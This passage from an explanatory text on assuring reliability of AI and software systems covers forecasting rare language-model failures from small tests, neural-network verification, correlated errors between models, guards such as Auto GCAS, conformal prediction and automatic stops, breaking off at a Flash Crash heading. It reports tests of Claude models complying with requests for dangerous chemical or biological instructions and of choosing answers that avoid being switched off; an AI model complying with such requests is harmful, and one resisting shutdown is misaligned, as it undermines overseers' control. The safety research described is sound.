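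More simulated runs can't reveal crashes caused by hazards that the simulator leaves out. Suppose a car crashes once in a million drives because other drivers cut in, and twice in a million because of ice, which the simulator doesn't include. With enough runs, testers could measure the first rate to within 1%, but they would still report only about a third of the true crash rate.

Mistakes about how drivers behave also affect the weights. If real drivers cut in dangerously three times as often as the simulator assumes, the estimated rate of crashes involving one such move will be a third of the true rate. For crashes that require two such moves, made independently, it will be a ninth. Dangerous moves are rare in driving records, so their probabilities are among the hardest to estimate. Engineers can compare the simulator with real driving on common events such as hard braking, but a good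 match there is only weak evidence that the simulator is right about crashes that occur once in millions of drives.

Simulator errors affect searches too. A crash may happen only because a simulated car brakes harder than any real one could, and no search will find a crash on ice if the simulator has no ice. These errors do less harm in a search than in an estimate, because engineers can try to reproduce a particular crash on a test track but have no comparable way to check a rate of one in a million.

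### Forecasting failures from small tests

A deployed language model may answer billions of queries a day, while safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI developer Anthropic, try to predict failures in deployment from these smaller tests.

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so it may usually refuse to explain how to make a poison gas but comply once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call the share of answers that comply the query's elicitation probability. A test with one answer per query would probably record a pass both for this query and for one with a probability of one in a trillion, though the first is far more dangerous. Jones and colleagues therefore measure the probability for each test query, then predict how high it will be for the worst query in a much larger set.

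They start by converting each elicitation probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. For each of the ten highest scores, they take the share *S* of test queries that score at least as high. Then they fit a straight line:

ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*

They estimate the worst of *n* queries by extending the line to the point where *S* is 1/*n*, which gives *ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and converting this score back into a probability. The line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or very small values. The extremes of a distribution approach one of three shapes under fairly general conditions, and the line is approximately straight for one of these, the Gumbel distribution. The researchers give reasons to expect this shape, but it remains an assumption for any new behaviour.

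Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the tenth highest probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. For simplicity, we can draw the line through just these two points. Each tenfold increase in queries then divides the exponent by 1.5, as it does from −6 to −4. The forecast for the highest probability is 10 to the power of −4/1.5, or about 0.2%, among 10,000 queries and about 1.7% among 100,000. At 100,000 queries, the developer should therefore expect some user to find one that works about once in 60 attempts, even though the best test query worked only once in 10,000.

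### How good the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues studied requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. For four versions of the Claude model, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and they underestimated it 34% of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the true value 72% of the time.

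The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. If this figure and the 72% refer to the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors averaged less than 0.02. But the difference between one in a billion and one in 300,000 matters at billions of queries a day.

In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific sentence containing the instructions. This takes little compute, but it leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test with 10,000 queries, they sampled at least 100 answers to each and looked for a keyword. 75% of the time, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

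A model can also be dangerous because small risks add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing harmful instructions, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and their forecasts were off by a factor of 20 on average when they used 1,000 test queries.

They also tried the method on behaviour that nobody had provoked. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions, some of which tested whether it would avoid being switched off. On average, the forecasts missed the highest probability of a bad answer by 5 percentage points. The forecasts missed by 14 points when no test prompt had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when forecasts matter most. A model may behave differently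 when it has to act instead of choosing between two written answers.

### What the forecasts can miss

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't test it under distribution shift, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. They forecast only up to 1,000 times the size of the test set, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have taken too much computation. They expect the line to extend further but haven't tested this.

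The line can fail even without distribution shift if a rare kind of query behaves differently from the rest. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the probability of this. If a share *ε* of queries is of the rare kind, the chance that it is absent from *m* test queries but present among *N* real ones is about:

e^(−*mε*) × (1 − e^(−*Nε*))

Suppose one query in 100,000 is of the rare kind. With 1,000 test queries and a million real ones, there is a 99% chance that the test contains none of them and real use contains at least one. The line then fits only the ordinary queries, even if it looks straight. For example, the bank's agent may handle English instructions well but fail on a rare mixture of two languages, and a test without that mixture can't show how dangerous it is.

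*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate the risk from each query, and also forecasts the risk from unseen queries. Its test used 7,725 queries, 25 versions of each of 309 requests. The researchers used 30% of the queries to forecast results on the other 70%, a set only a little more than twice as large. A random split also tends to put versions of the same request in both sets, which makes the forecast easier than it would be in practice.

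*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) focuses on individual rare events, and its estimates could be used in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* gives a method for estimating the probability of rare behaviour under a stated distribution of prompts, without access to a model's internal workings. It presents this as a response to the limits of simulations such as OpenAI's, which test models on prompts like those in real use but become imprecise for very rare events. Because the distribution is stated, others can check it, but the probability applies to real use only if users write the same kinds of prompts in roughly the same proportions.

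### How a solver proves a property

Formal verification can rule out failures for a whole region of inputs. Engineers write a property with two parts, a condition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs must then satisfy. A program called a solver searches for an input that meets the first condition but leads to an output that breaks the second. If it finds one, the engineers can run this counterexample to confirm the failure. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in the region, including those nobody would have thought to test.

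Trying every input is impossible, so solvers calculate limits on what the network can output. Many networks consist of neurons that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output it if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. For example, a tiny network might have two inputs, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1. One neuron outputs *x* − *y* if that is positive, another outputs *y* − *x* if that is positive, and the network adds the two outputs. The engineers want to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5.

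Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so a quick calculation shows only that the sum is at most 2. That isn't enough for the proof, so the solver splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is at least as large as *y*, the second neuron outputs zero and the sum is at most 1. If *x* is smaller, the first neuron outputs zero and the sum is again at most 1. One of the two cases must hold, so the proof is complete.

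Every neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers avoid checking most of them by tightening the limits first and splitting into cases only where they have to.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The 45 ACAS Xu neural networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons. It takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, calculates a score for each of five possible instructions, and gives the instruction with the lowest score. A property might require that the network never advises an aircraft to stay on course when another is straight ahead and approaching.

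Researchers have used these networks to compare solvers for years. Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 combinations to check. The first attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, gave each solver under two minutes per combination. Three of the 13 solvers settled all 186, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

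A proof here covers infinitely many combinations of position and speed, which no amount of testing could do. But it covers only the stated property, so a network that satisfies every property that applies to it can still give bad advice in situations those properties don't cover. A counterexample also doesn't show how often the network would violate the property in flight, so engineers need an operational profile to judge how much the violation matters.

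### What solvers can handle

The competition grew from 8 teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 11 teams and 30 sets in 2026 (Ladner and colleagues, 2026). The best solver settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94%. Some of its results follow, with the size of each network given in parameters, which are mostly weights.

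| Task of the network | Parameters | Property | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Rules for the advice in given situations | 186 of 186 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | Same class throughout a region around a sentence and its rewordings | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Database and video-streaming tasks | 33,000 to 37 million | Errors stay within limits, or a larger input gives a larger output | 194 of 194 |
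| Recognising objects indoors | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Same answer after a tiny camera movement | 99 of 100 |
| Generating pictures of a car ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | Distance in the picture matches the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
| Sorting photos into 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same answer after slight changes to the pixels | 160 of 200 |

"Settled" means the solver found a proof or a counterexample. For the sentence classifiers, 662 of the 1,080 answers were counterexamples, so most of the properties were false.

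The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, far fewer than the billions in a large language model. Difficulty also depends on how many inputs can vary. The picture generators are large, but only five of their inputs vary. Photo classifiers are harder because thousands of pixel values can change at once. The competition also includes transformers, the type of network behind language models, but these have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test photos correctly.

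The regions are also often tiny. In the indoor task, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. For the transformers, no pixel value may change by more than 1/255 of its full range, which a person would hardly notice.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One network in the competition classifies 83.5% of small photos correctly. For 66% of the photos, a solver can also prove that the answer stays correct if no pixel value changes by more than 2/255. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. Neither network reaches even one nine (90%) on unaltered photos, so proving that an answer is stable is of limited use to someone who needs the answer to be right.

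### Errors in the proofs

Solvers are programs and have faults too. According to Ladner and colleagues, the winning solver gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and another solver gave 94 such answers. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, gave none.

The number of errors may be higher, since the organisers usually don't know the right answer. If one solver claims a proof and another claims a counterexample, the organisers check the counterexample, and if it works, the proof is wrong. But if no solver finds a counterexample, a false proof goes unnoticed. Some problems have hidden counterexamples or known answers so that the organisers can catch such mistakes. Eventually, the organisers want solvers to produce proofs that other programs can check.

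Many solvers also treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, and different machines may round differently. A network that narrowly satisfies a property in theory may therefore slightly violate it in use. The organisers now run each counterexample on a fixed version of the software, but they acknowledge that results very close to the limit can still depend on the details of the calculation. Engineers can leave a safety margin, for example by proving that a score stays below 0.99 when the real limit is 1.

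### Why nobody can prove that a car recognises every pedestrian

To prove that a car's vision system recognises every pedestrian, engineers would have to describe exactly, in terms of pixel values, every image that contains a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to write such a description, because pedestrians can be children, people in wheelchairs or people half hidden behind a parked van, in any light and any clothes. If engineers had one, they could use it to detect pedestrians and wouldn't need a learned system.

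The nearest property in the competition concerns a simplified version of YOLO, a network that detects objects in images. Given an image containing a known object, the solver has to show that at least one of the network's detections still identifies the object with enough confidence, however the pixel values change within a small limit. The images measure only 52 by 52 pixels. Such a proof for a picture of a pedestrian might no longer apply if the pedestrian moved by a single pixel, because many of the values along the outline could change by more than the limit. Ten thousand such proofs would cover only slight variations of 10,000 pictures, and engineers would still have to ask whether those pictures represent what the car will meet.

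The same problem arises with language. To verify the sentence classifiers, researchers collected different wordings of a sentence, used a language model to turn each into a list of numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. A solver can then prove that a small classifier gives the right answer for every point in the box. But a user may choose a wording that falls outside it, and nobody has verified the language model that produces the numbers.

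Some properties of learned systems are easy to state. The bank could try to prove that its model never lowers a transfer's fraud score when only the amount increases. The competition already includes properties of this type. The bank could also verify a simple guard around the model instead of the model itself. But "block every fraudulent payment" has the same problem as "recognise every pedestrian", because the payment details don't show whether the account holder agreed to the payment.

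Another network could define the images. The image generators in the competition produce images of a car ahead from five numbers, which set the distance and four other features of the scene. A solver can check a property for every image that a generator produces from a range of these numbers. Engineers could do the same with a generator that draws pedestrians, and perhaps prove that a detector recognises every pedestrian it draws. They would still have to show that the generator can draw every pedestrian the car might meet, which is the same difficulty they have with a simulator.

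## Second models and guards that check each decision

A system can be more reliable than the AI model inside it if something else catches the model's mistakes before they take effect. The bank could run a second model on every payment, put a simple program between the model and the payment network, or let the model leave some payments undecided. How much each of these helps depends on which of the model's mistakes it catches.

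### When two checks miss the same case

Suppose the bank has two fraud checks, each of which misses one fraud in 1,000, and it blocks a payment if either raises an alarm. If the checks fail independently, both miss the same fraud one time in a million. But if the second check misses a tenth of the frauds that the first one misses, the pair misses one in 10,000. That is a tenth as many as a single check misses, but a hundred times as many as two independent checks would miss.

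A common-cause failure occurs when several components fail on the same input for a shared reason. Engineers can do a lot to prevent this in hardware. Butler and Finelli, whose flight-computer study appeared earlier, think it reasonable to assume that physical faults are independent if the components have separate housings and power supplies. But faults in a program come from human reasoning, so physically separating the components doesn't make those faults independent.

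Redundancy in software usually means having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli show why this is attractive. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the voting system has about a 10⁻⁸ probability of failing in an hour. Without independence, they say, that probability could be anywhere between zero and about 1%.

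Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption on conventional software. They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests, because a shared set could have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

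Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently, and eight failed together on two of those cases. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in versions from both universities. They suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

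Voting among three versions would still have reduced failures by a factor of 19. By their counts, the average version failed on 702 cases in a million, while at least two of three versions picked at random would have failed together on an average of 37. If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been over 600.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson stress that it doesn't show multiple versions never work. Supporters of the technique attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what the study had done.

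Butler and Finelli show that engineers can't test their own versions for independence when failures are very rare. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as independence would predict. A test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low. So although experiments can disprove independence for unreliable systems, they can't establish it for extremely reliable ones.

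The bank has the same difficulty with its two fraud checks. To show at 95% confidence that the second check misses no more than one in 1,000 of the frauds that get past the first, the bank needs 3,000 frauds that the first check missed and the second caught. Collecting them takes about 3 million frauds, or nine and a half years of the bank's traffic. Testing the pair as a single system would take just as long.

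AI has made it easier to produce extra versions of a program, but the versions still don't fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using programs written by coding agents from five companies. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post about the results, reports 69 programs, 23 in each of three programming languages. They failed less often than the students' programs. But two or more of the Pascal programs failed together on 426 cases, where the blogger calculates that independence would give 6. The Rust programs had 424 joint failures compared with an expected 6, and the Python programs had 424 compared with an expected 57. The similar totals suggest that the agents made much the same mistake in all three languages, though the post doesn't investigate this.

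### Different language models, similar mistakes

If the bank uses language models as its two checks, buying them from different companies may not make their errors independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong answers. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

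Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Shared errors also affect tests in which one model marks another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too.

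Comparing models' shared failures with random choice is a weak test, because some wrong answers tempt almost everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Even after this adjustment, the 38 models they tested shared more failures than chance would explain.

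Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which pairs would fail together. They took the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts and measured how much each pair's answers shrank when compressed into one file. Texts that share patterns compress better together. After correcting for which characters each model used, the least similar group of pairs had about half as much shared failure as the most similar group. How much the answers differed in meaning made almost no difference. A developer could use this measure to choose a second model, but Tieman and Markou haven't tested whether a system built that way makes fewer mistakes.

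Voting can even do worse than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. The comparison is a little unfair to voting because the panel included models that were right less than 60% of the time, and a panel of only the strongest models might have done better.

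When models estimate numbers, averaging their answers helps only as far as their errors differ. If *N* models have errors of equal size and each pair has a correlation of *r*, their average is as good as that of this many independent models:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models, so 30 of them are worth only 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, those three are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The study cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which would make three people worth 1.9 to 2.5 independent ones.

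*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) reports a more hopeful result and concludes that combining models could make a system more robust. On 500 everyday calculation problems, the correlation between five models' failures ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65. For two models that err rarely and equally often, this correlation is roughly the share of one model's mistakes that the other also makes. If it stayed the same at the bank's much lower error rates, a second model would reduce missed frauds by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6. That may well be worth paying for, but it is far less than the factor of 1,000 that independent errors would give.

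### How a guard works

A guard avoids some of this overlap because its job is different from the model's and simpler. The model can only propose a decision, which the guard checks against fixed limits. The guard allows the decision if it is within those limits, and otherwise a safe fallback takes over.

For example, the bank's model proposes to release a transfer of £40,000. The guard, a short piece of ordinary code, checks whether the account is open, whether the sum is within the customer's limit, and whether the customer has confirmed the recipient. If any check fails, the bank holds the payment and contacts the customer. The guard limits the damage a wrong decision can do but does not detect fraud itself. Because its code is short, engineers can test it thoroughly or even prove that it is correct. They must also ensure that no payment can bypass it.

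*Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, a set of slides by Rushby, presents a theory of how much reliability such a guard adds. Suppose the model proposes a dangerous transfer once in 1,000 payments, and the engineers are 99% sure that the guard has no faults. A guard without faults stops every dangerous transfer, so a payment can go wrong only if the guard is faulty. Even if a faulty guard stops none of them, the chance that a payment goes wrong is at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. The engineers don't have to assume that the model and the guard fail on different inputs, because the calculation already covers a faulty guard that fails on every input where the model does.

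This makes confidence that a simple guard has no faults more useful than a low measured failure rate for a second model. But the result averages over the engineers' uncertainty about whether the guard is faulty. If it is, the bank could have one bad payment in 1,000, not one in 100,000. Having no faults also means that the guard's limits cover every dangerous transfer, so engineers have to validate the limits as well as check that the code is correct.

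Designers need to plan the fallback as carefully as the guard. Knight and Leveson describe two early conventional software systems that each ran a pair of programs and compared the results. On the Airbus A310, the slat and flap controls disconnected if the programs disagreed by more than a set amount for too long, since the aircraft could still fly and land safely. On the Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. The bank can hold a payment for an hour, but a car on a motorway can't do nothing, so its designers have to decide in advance what counts as safe.

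### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force introduced on its F-16 fighters in 2014, is a well-known guard that checks human pilots instead of an AI. It is also conventional software. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they pass out in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate too long on a target. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, so the system takes the controls.

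Many times a second, Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's position, speed and attitude to calculate the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover now. It compares this path with a stored terrain map. As long as the path clears the ground by a safe margin, the system does nothing. If the aircraft is about to lose that margin and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard, and then returns control to the pilot.

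The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has saved more than ten pilots. In 2016, a trainee over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his aircraft dived towards the desert until the system pulled it up. These rescues show that the guard works in real emergencies, but calculating its failure rate would also require a count of the emergencies in which it acted too late or not at all.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive on purpose, and a sudden pull-up during an attack or close to another aircraft could itself be fatal. If the system made ten checks a second and activated wrongly on only one check in a million, each aircraft would have a false activation about every 28 flying hours, and pilots would soon switch the system off.

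The system keeps false activations rare by waiting until almost the last moment when it can still recover the aircraft. By then, a pilot who was flying low on purpose would normally have pulled up. Waiting also leaves less room for errors in the map or the predicted path, so the designers had to balance the risk of acting too late against the risk of false activations. Rushby says false alarms from guards in general are a danger as well as a nuisance.

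### Guards that need AI to see

Auto GCAS can be simple because the ground doesn't move, so the system needs only ordinary navigation instruments and a map. Bloomfield and Rushby give the similar example of an AI-controlled drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace. Conventional navigation and guidance can detect when the drone is about to leave and turn it back.

A guard for a self-driving car needs the locations of other road users, which usually come from a neural network. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian and the guard relies on the same data, the guard will approve a path that hits the pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore separate systems with guards that engineers can assure by conventional means from systems with guards that depend on AI.

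More sensors don't necessarily solve the problem. The Uber test car that killed a woman wheeling a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018 had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, so it never correctly predicted her path. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a particularly poor way of combining sensors. They say nobody knows how to assure the better methods that now exist, either.

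A car can have a guard that doesn't use AI, such as a radar that triggers the brakes when something is close ahead. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that forward collisions are only one of many dangers. One study of accidents involving human drivers lists 37 categories, and tests of existing emergency brakes found them somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. Braking hard for every unidentified object would also be unpleasant, and possibly dangerous.

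They prefer to put a second AI system between the main one and the simple guard. Nuclear plants use a similar arrangement with conventional software. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if the plant leaves its normal range, and a separate system shuts it down as a last resort. In a car, the main AI might take an object ahead for a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The emergency brake would then detect an obstacle and stop the car abruptly. A second AI that treated every unidentified object as an obstacle could have changed lanes well before that. Engineers don't need strong assurance for this middle layer, because it only has to make emergency stops rare enough to tolerate.

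They also suggest giving the car several simple guards, each for one set of conditions. One could use radar and braking in slow traffic, and another could use longer-range cameras and speed control on motorways. Another component then has to recognise the conditions correctly, but that is easier than recognising everything on the road. Sometimes the best solution is to change the task, for example by running a driverless shuttle on its own track so that it doesn't need to recognise other traffic.

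### Can the AI itself earn trust?

Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, which they call the dependability perspective, relies on the AI as little as possible and bases the case for safety on conventional components. They contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, the view that developers can justify confidence in the AI itself by how they train, analyse, test and restrict it. Several autonomous vehicle groups propose listing a learned component's requirements and hazards, collecting enough good training data to cover them all, and training the component with well-established tools.

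Bloomfield and Rushby consider this good practice but not enough. Training needs so much data that another AI system often labels it, so nobody can assume the labels are right. Mathematical proof can't yet make up for this, as the previous section explained. In his slides, Rushby suggests using a second learned system to check whether each new input resembles the training data, but he says he has no evidence yet that it works.

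Their objections are strongest where a failure can kill. They accept that systems that pose no immediate danger to life may need only modest confidence, which proper testing might provide. The bank could therefore rely on testing for refused cards. For large transfers, where no feasible test is long enough, it should rely on a guard for as much protection as possible. But the guard can't tell whether a transfer within the limits is fraudulent, so the bank still depends on the model for that.

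### Leaving cases undecided

A model can also abstain, leaving a case undecided when its confidence is too low. The bank then refers the payment to a person or holds it until the customer confirms. If the model's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes, abstaining more often should mean that it gets a smaller share of its decisions wrong.

Suppose the bank's model makes 864 mistakes a day and abstains on the 1% of payments where it is least confident. If 90% of its mistakes are among those payments, only 86 remain, and its error rate drops from one in 10,000 to about one in 100,000. But this leaves 86,400 payments a day undecided. If the model's confidence is unrelated to its mistakes, abstaining on 1% of payments removes only about nine mistakes. The most accurate agent in the study by Rabanser and colleagues came close to this, as it was barely better than guessing at telling its successes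 from its failures.

A system can also abstain when its models disagree, but this doesn't catch errors that all the models share. In the Colombian law test, all 15 models were right on 95 of the 305 questions and all were wrong on five. A panel that answered only when the models were unanimous would decide at most a third of the questions, and up to 5% of its answers would be wrong. Manrique and colleagues found that some of the hardest questions were unfair, for instance because they referred to a document that the models hadn't received, so flaws in the test may partly explain those five.

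### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, uses a model's output to produce a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of including the true one. The bank first takes past payments with known outcomes and scores how badly the model's output fitted the true answer in each case. For a 99% guarantee, it finds the limit that about 99% of these scores don't exceed. For each new payment, it then keeps every answer whose score is within that limit, which can leave "genuine", "fraud", both or neither. The bank acts if exactly one answer remains and otherwise refers the payment.

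If new payments come from the same mix as the past ones, the answers kept will include the true one at least 99% of the time. This holds no matter how poor the model is, though a poor model will keep both answers more often and so decide fewer cases.

However, the 99% guarantee is an average over all payments, so the method could be right on 99.9% of card purchases but only 60% of first-time transfers abroad. Frauds are so rare that the bank could meet even a 99.9% guarantee by always answering "genuine".

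The bank can fix this by setting a separate limit for frauds. To guarantee that it keeps the answer "fraud" for 99.9% of them, it needs at least 999 past frauds. The guarantee also averages over the sets of past frauds the bank might have drawn, so with exactly 999 it still has about a one-in-seven chance of drawing a set that leads it to miss more than 0.2% of frauds, twice the rate it planned for.

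The errors can also concentrate in the cases the model decides. When the method keeps both answers, one of them must be right, so those cases never count toward the permitted 1% of errors. If the model decides only a tenth of all payments, up to 10% of its decisions could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

The guarantee fails under distribution shift, because past payments no longer represent new ones. Even without a shift, the method still needs about 3.1 billion past payments with known outcomes, roughly a year's worth, to meet the bank's target of 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ serious errors per decision. With fewer, it keeps both answers for every payment, so the model can't decide any of them.

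## Limits and automatic stops

Checks on single decisions let some mistakes through. If a fault makes a system repeat a mistake, the damage depends largely on how long the system keeps running. Its owners can shorten that time with an automatic stop, or limit how much the system can do before anyone stops it.

### How harm accumulates

After a fault begins, the number of wrong decisions is roughly:

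wrong decisions = decision rate × share wrong × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose an update to the bank's model makes 5% of its decisions wrong. At 100 decisions a second, that is five mistakes a second. If staff take ten minutes to notice the problem, agree on what to do and switch the model off, the bank makes 3,000 wrong decisions. At its usual rate of 864 wrong decisions a day, it would take three and a half days to make that many. If a program detects the fault and stops the model in two seconds, the bank makes ten.

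Releasing the update to only 1% of payments at first also helps, because mistakes then accumulate a hundred times more slowly. Faster detection does little if the other steps are slow, as when a monitor detects the fault within a second but staff then spend ten minutes discussing whether to stop.

### Finding a signal

A program can stop the model only if it has some sign that the model is going wrong. The bank has to monitor something it can measure immediately, such as the share of payments the model blocks. It can't use the share of wrong decisions, because it doesn't know at the time which ones are wrong. A customer may notice a fraudulent transfer only weeks later, when she reads her statement.

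Suppose the model normally blocks one payment in 1,000, and the faulty update makes it block another 5% of payments, all of them honest. The bank handles 200 payments in two seconds. The model normally blocks none or perhaps one of these, but with the fault it blocks about ten. If a program stops the model whenever it blocks six or more payments in two seconds, the program has about a 94% chance of catching the fault in the first two seconds. On normal traffic, it would stop the model by chance about once a year.

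This assumes that blocked payments arrive independently. A criminal who tried hundreds of stolen card numbers in a minute would also trigger the stop, while the model was correctly blocking the fraudulent payments.

Missed frauds are harder to detect. If the update instead makes the model miss half of the 864 frauds a day, blocked payments drop by only about 5%, which ordinary changes in traffic could easily hide. If customers take three weeks to report the frauds, about 9,000 get through before the bank hears of the first ones.

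### Knight Capital

Two well-documented failures in US financial markets show how much the time before a stop matters. Machine learning caused neither of them.

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, traces the loss to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

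The program still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This function sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order had been filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether the old function still worked. In 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace the function and reused the setting that had once switched on the old function. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the technician's work.

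Knight had installed the code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. But the stock exchange programme that needed it didn't open until 1 August, so no live orders could expose the mistake before then.

When the market opened, the eighth server ran the old function, which no longer detected when an order had been filled and kept sending more orders. Knight's program turned 212 customer orders into millions of small ones, which led to over 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

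From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails with an error message that named the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening, so they spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and doing it. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians searched for the cause while the program kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began making the same error as the eighth.

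Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but hadn't connected the limit to the program that sent the orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. That is an average of $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit of $2 million would probably have stopped the trading within seconds. Staff had to rely on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits, raised no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

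Knight also could have used a much better signal than the bank can. The SEC points out that Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Counting both would have shown that something was wrong long before anyone knew the cause.

### The Flash Crash

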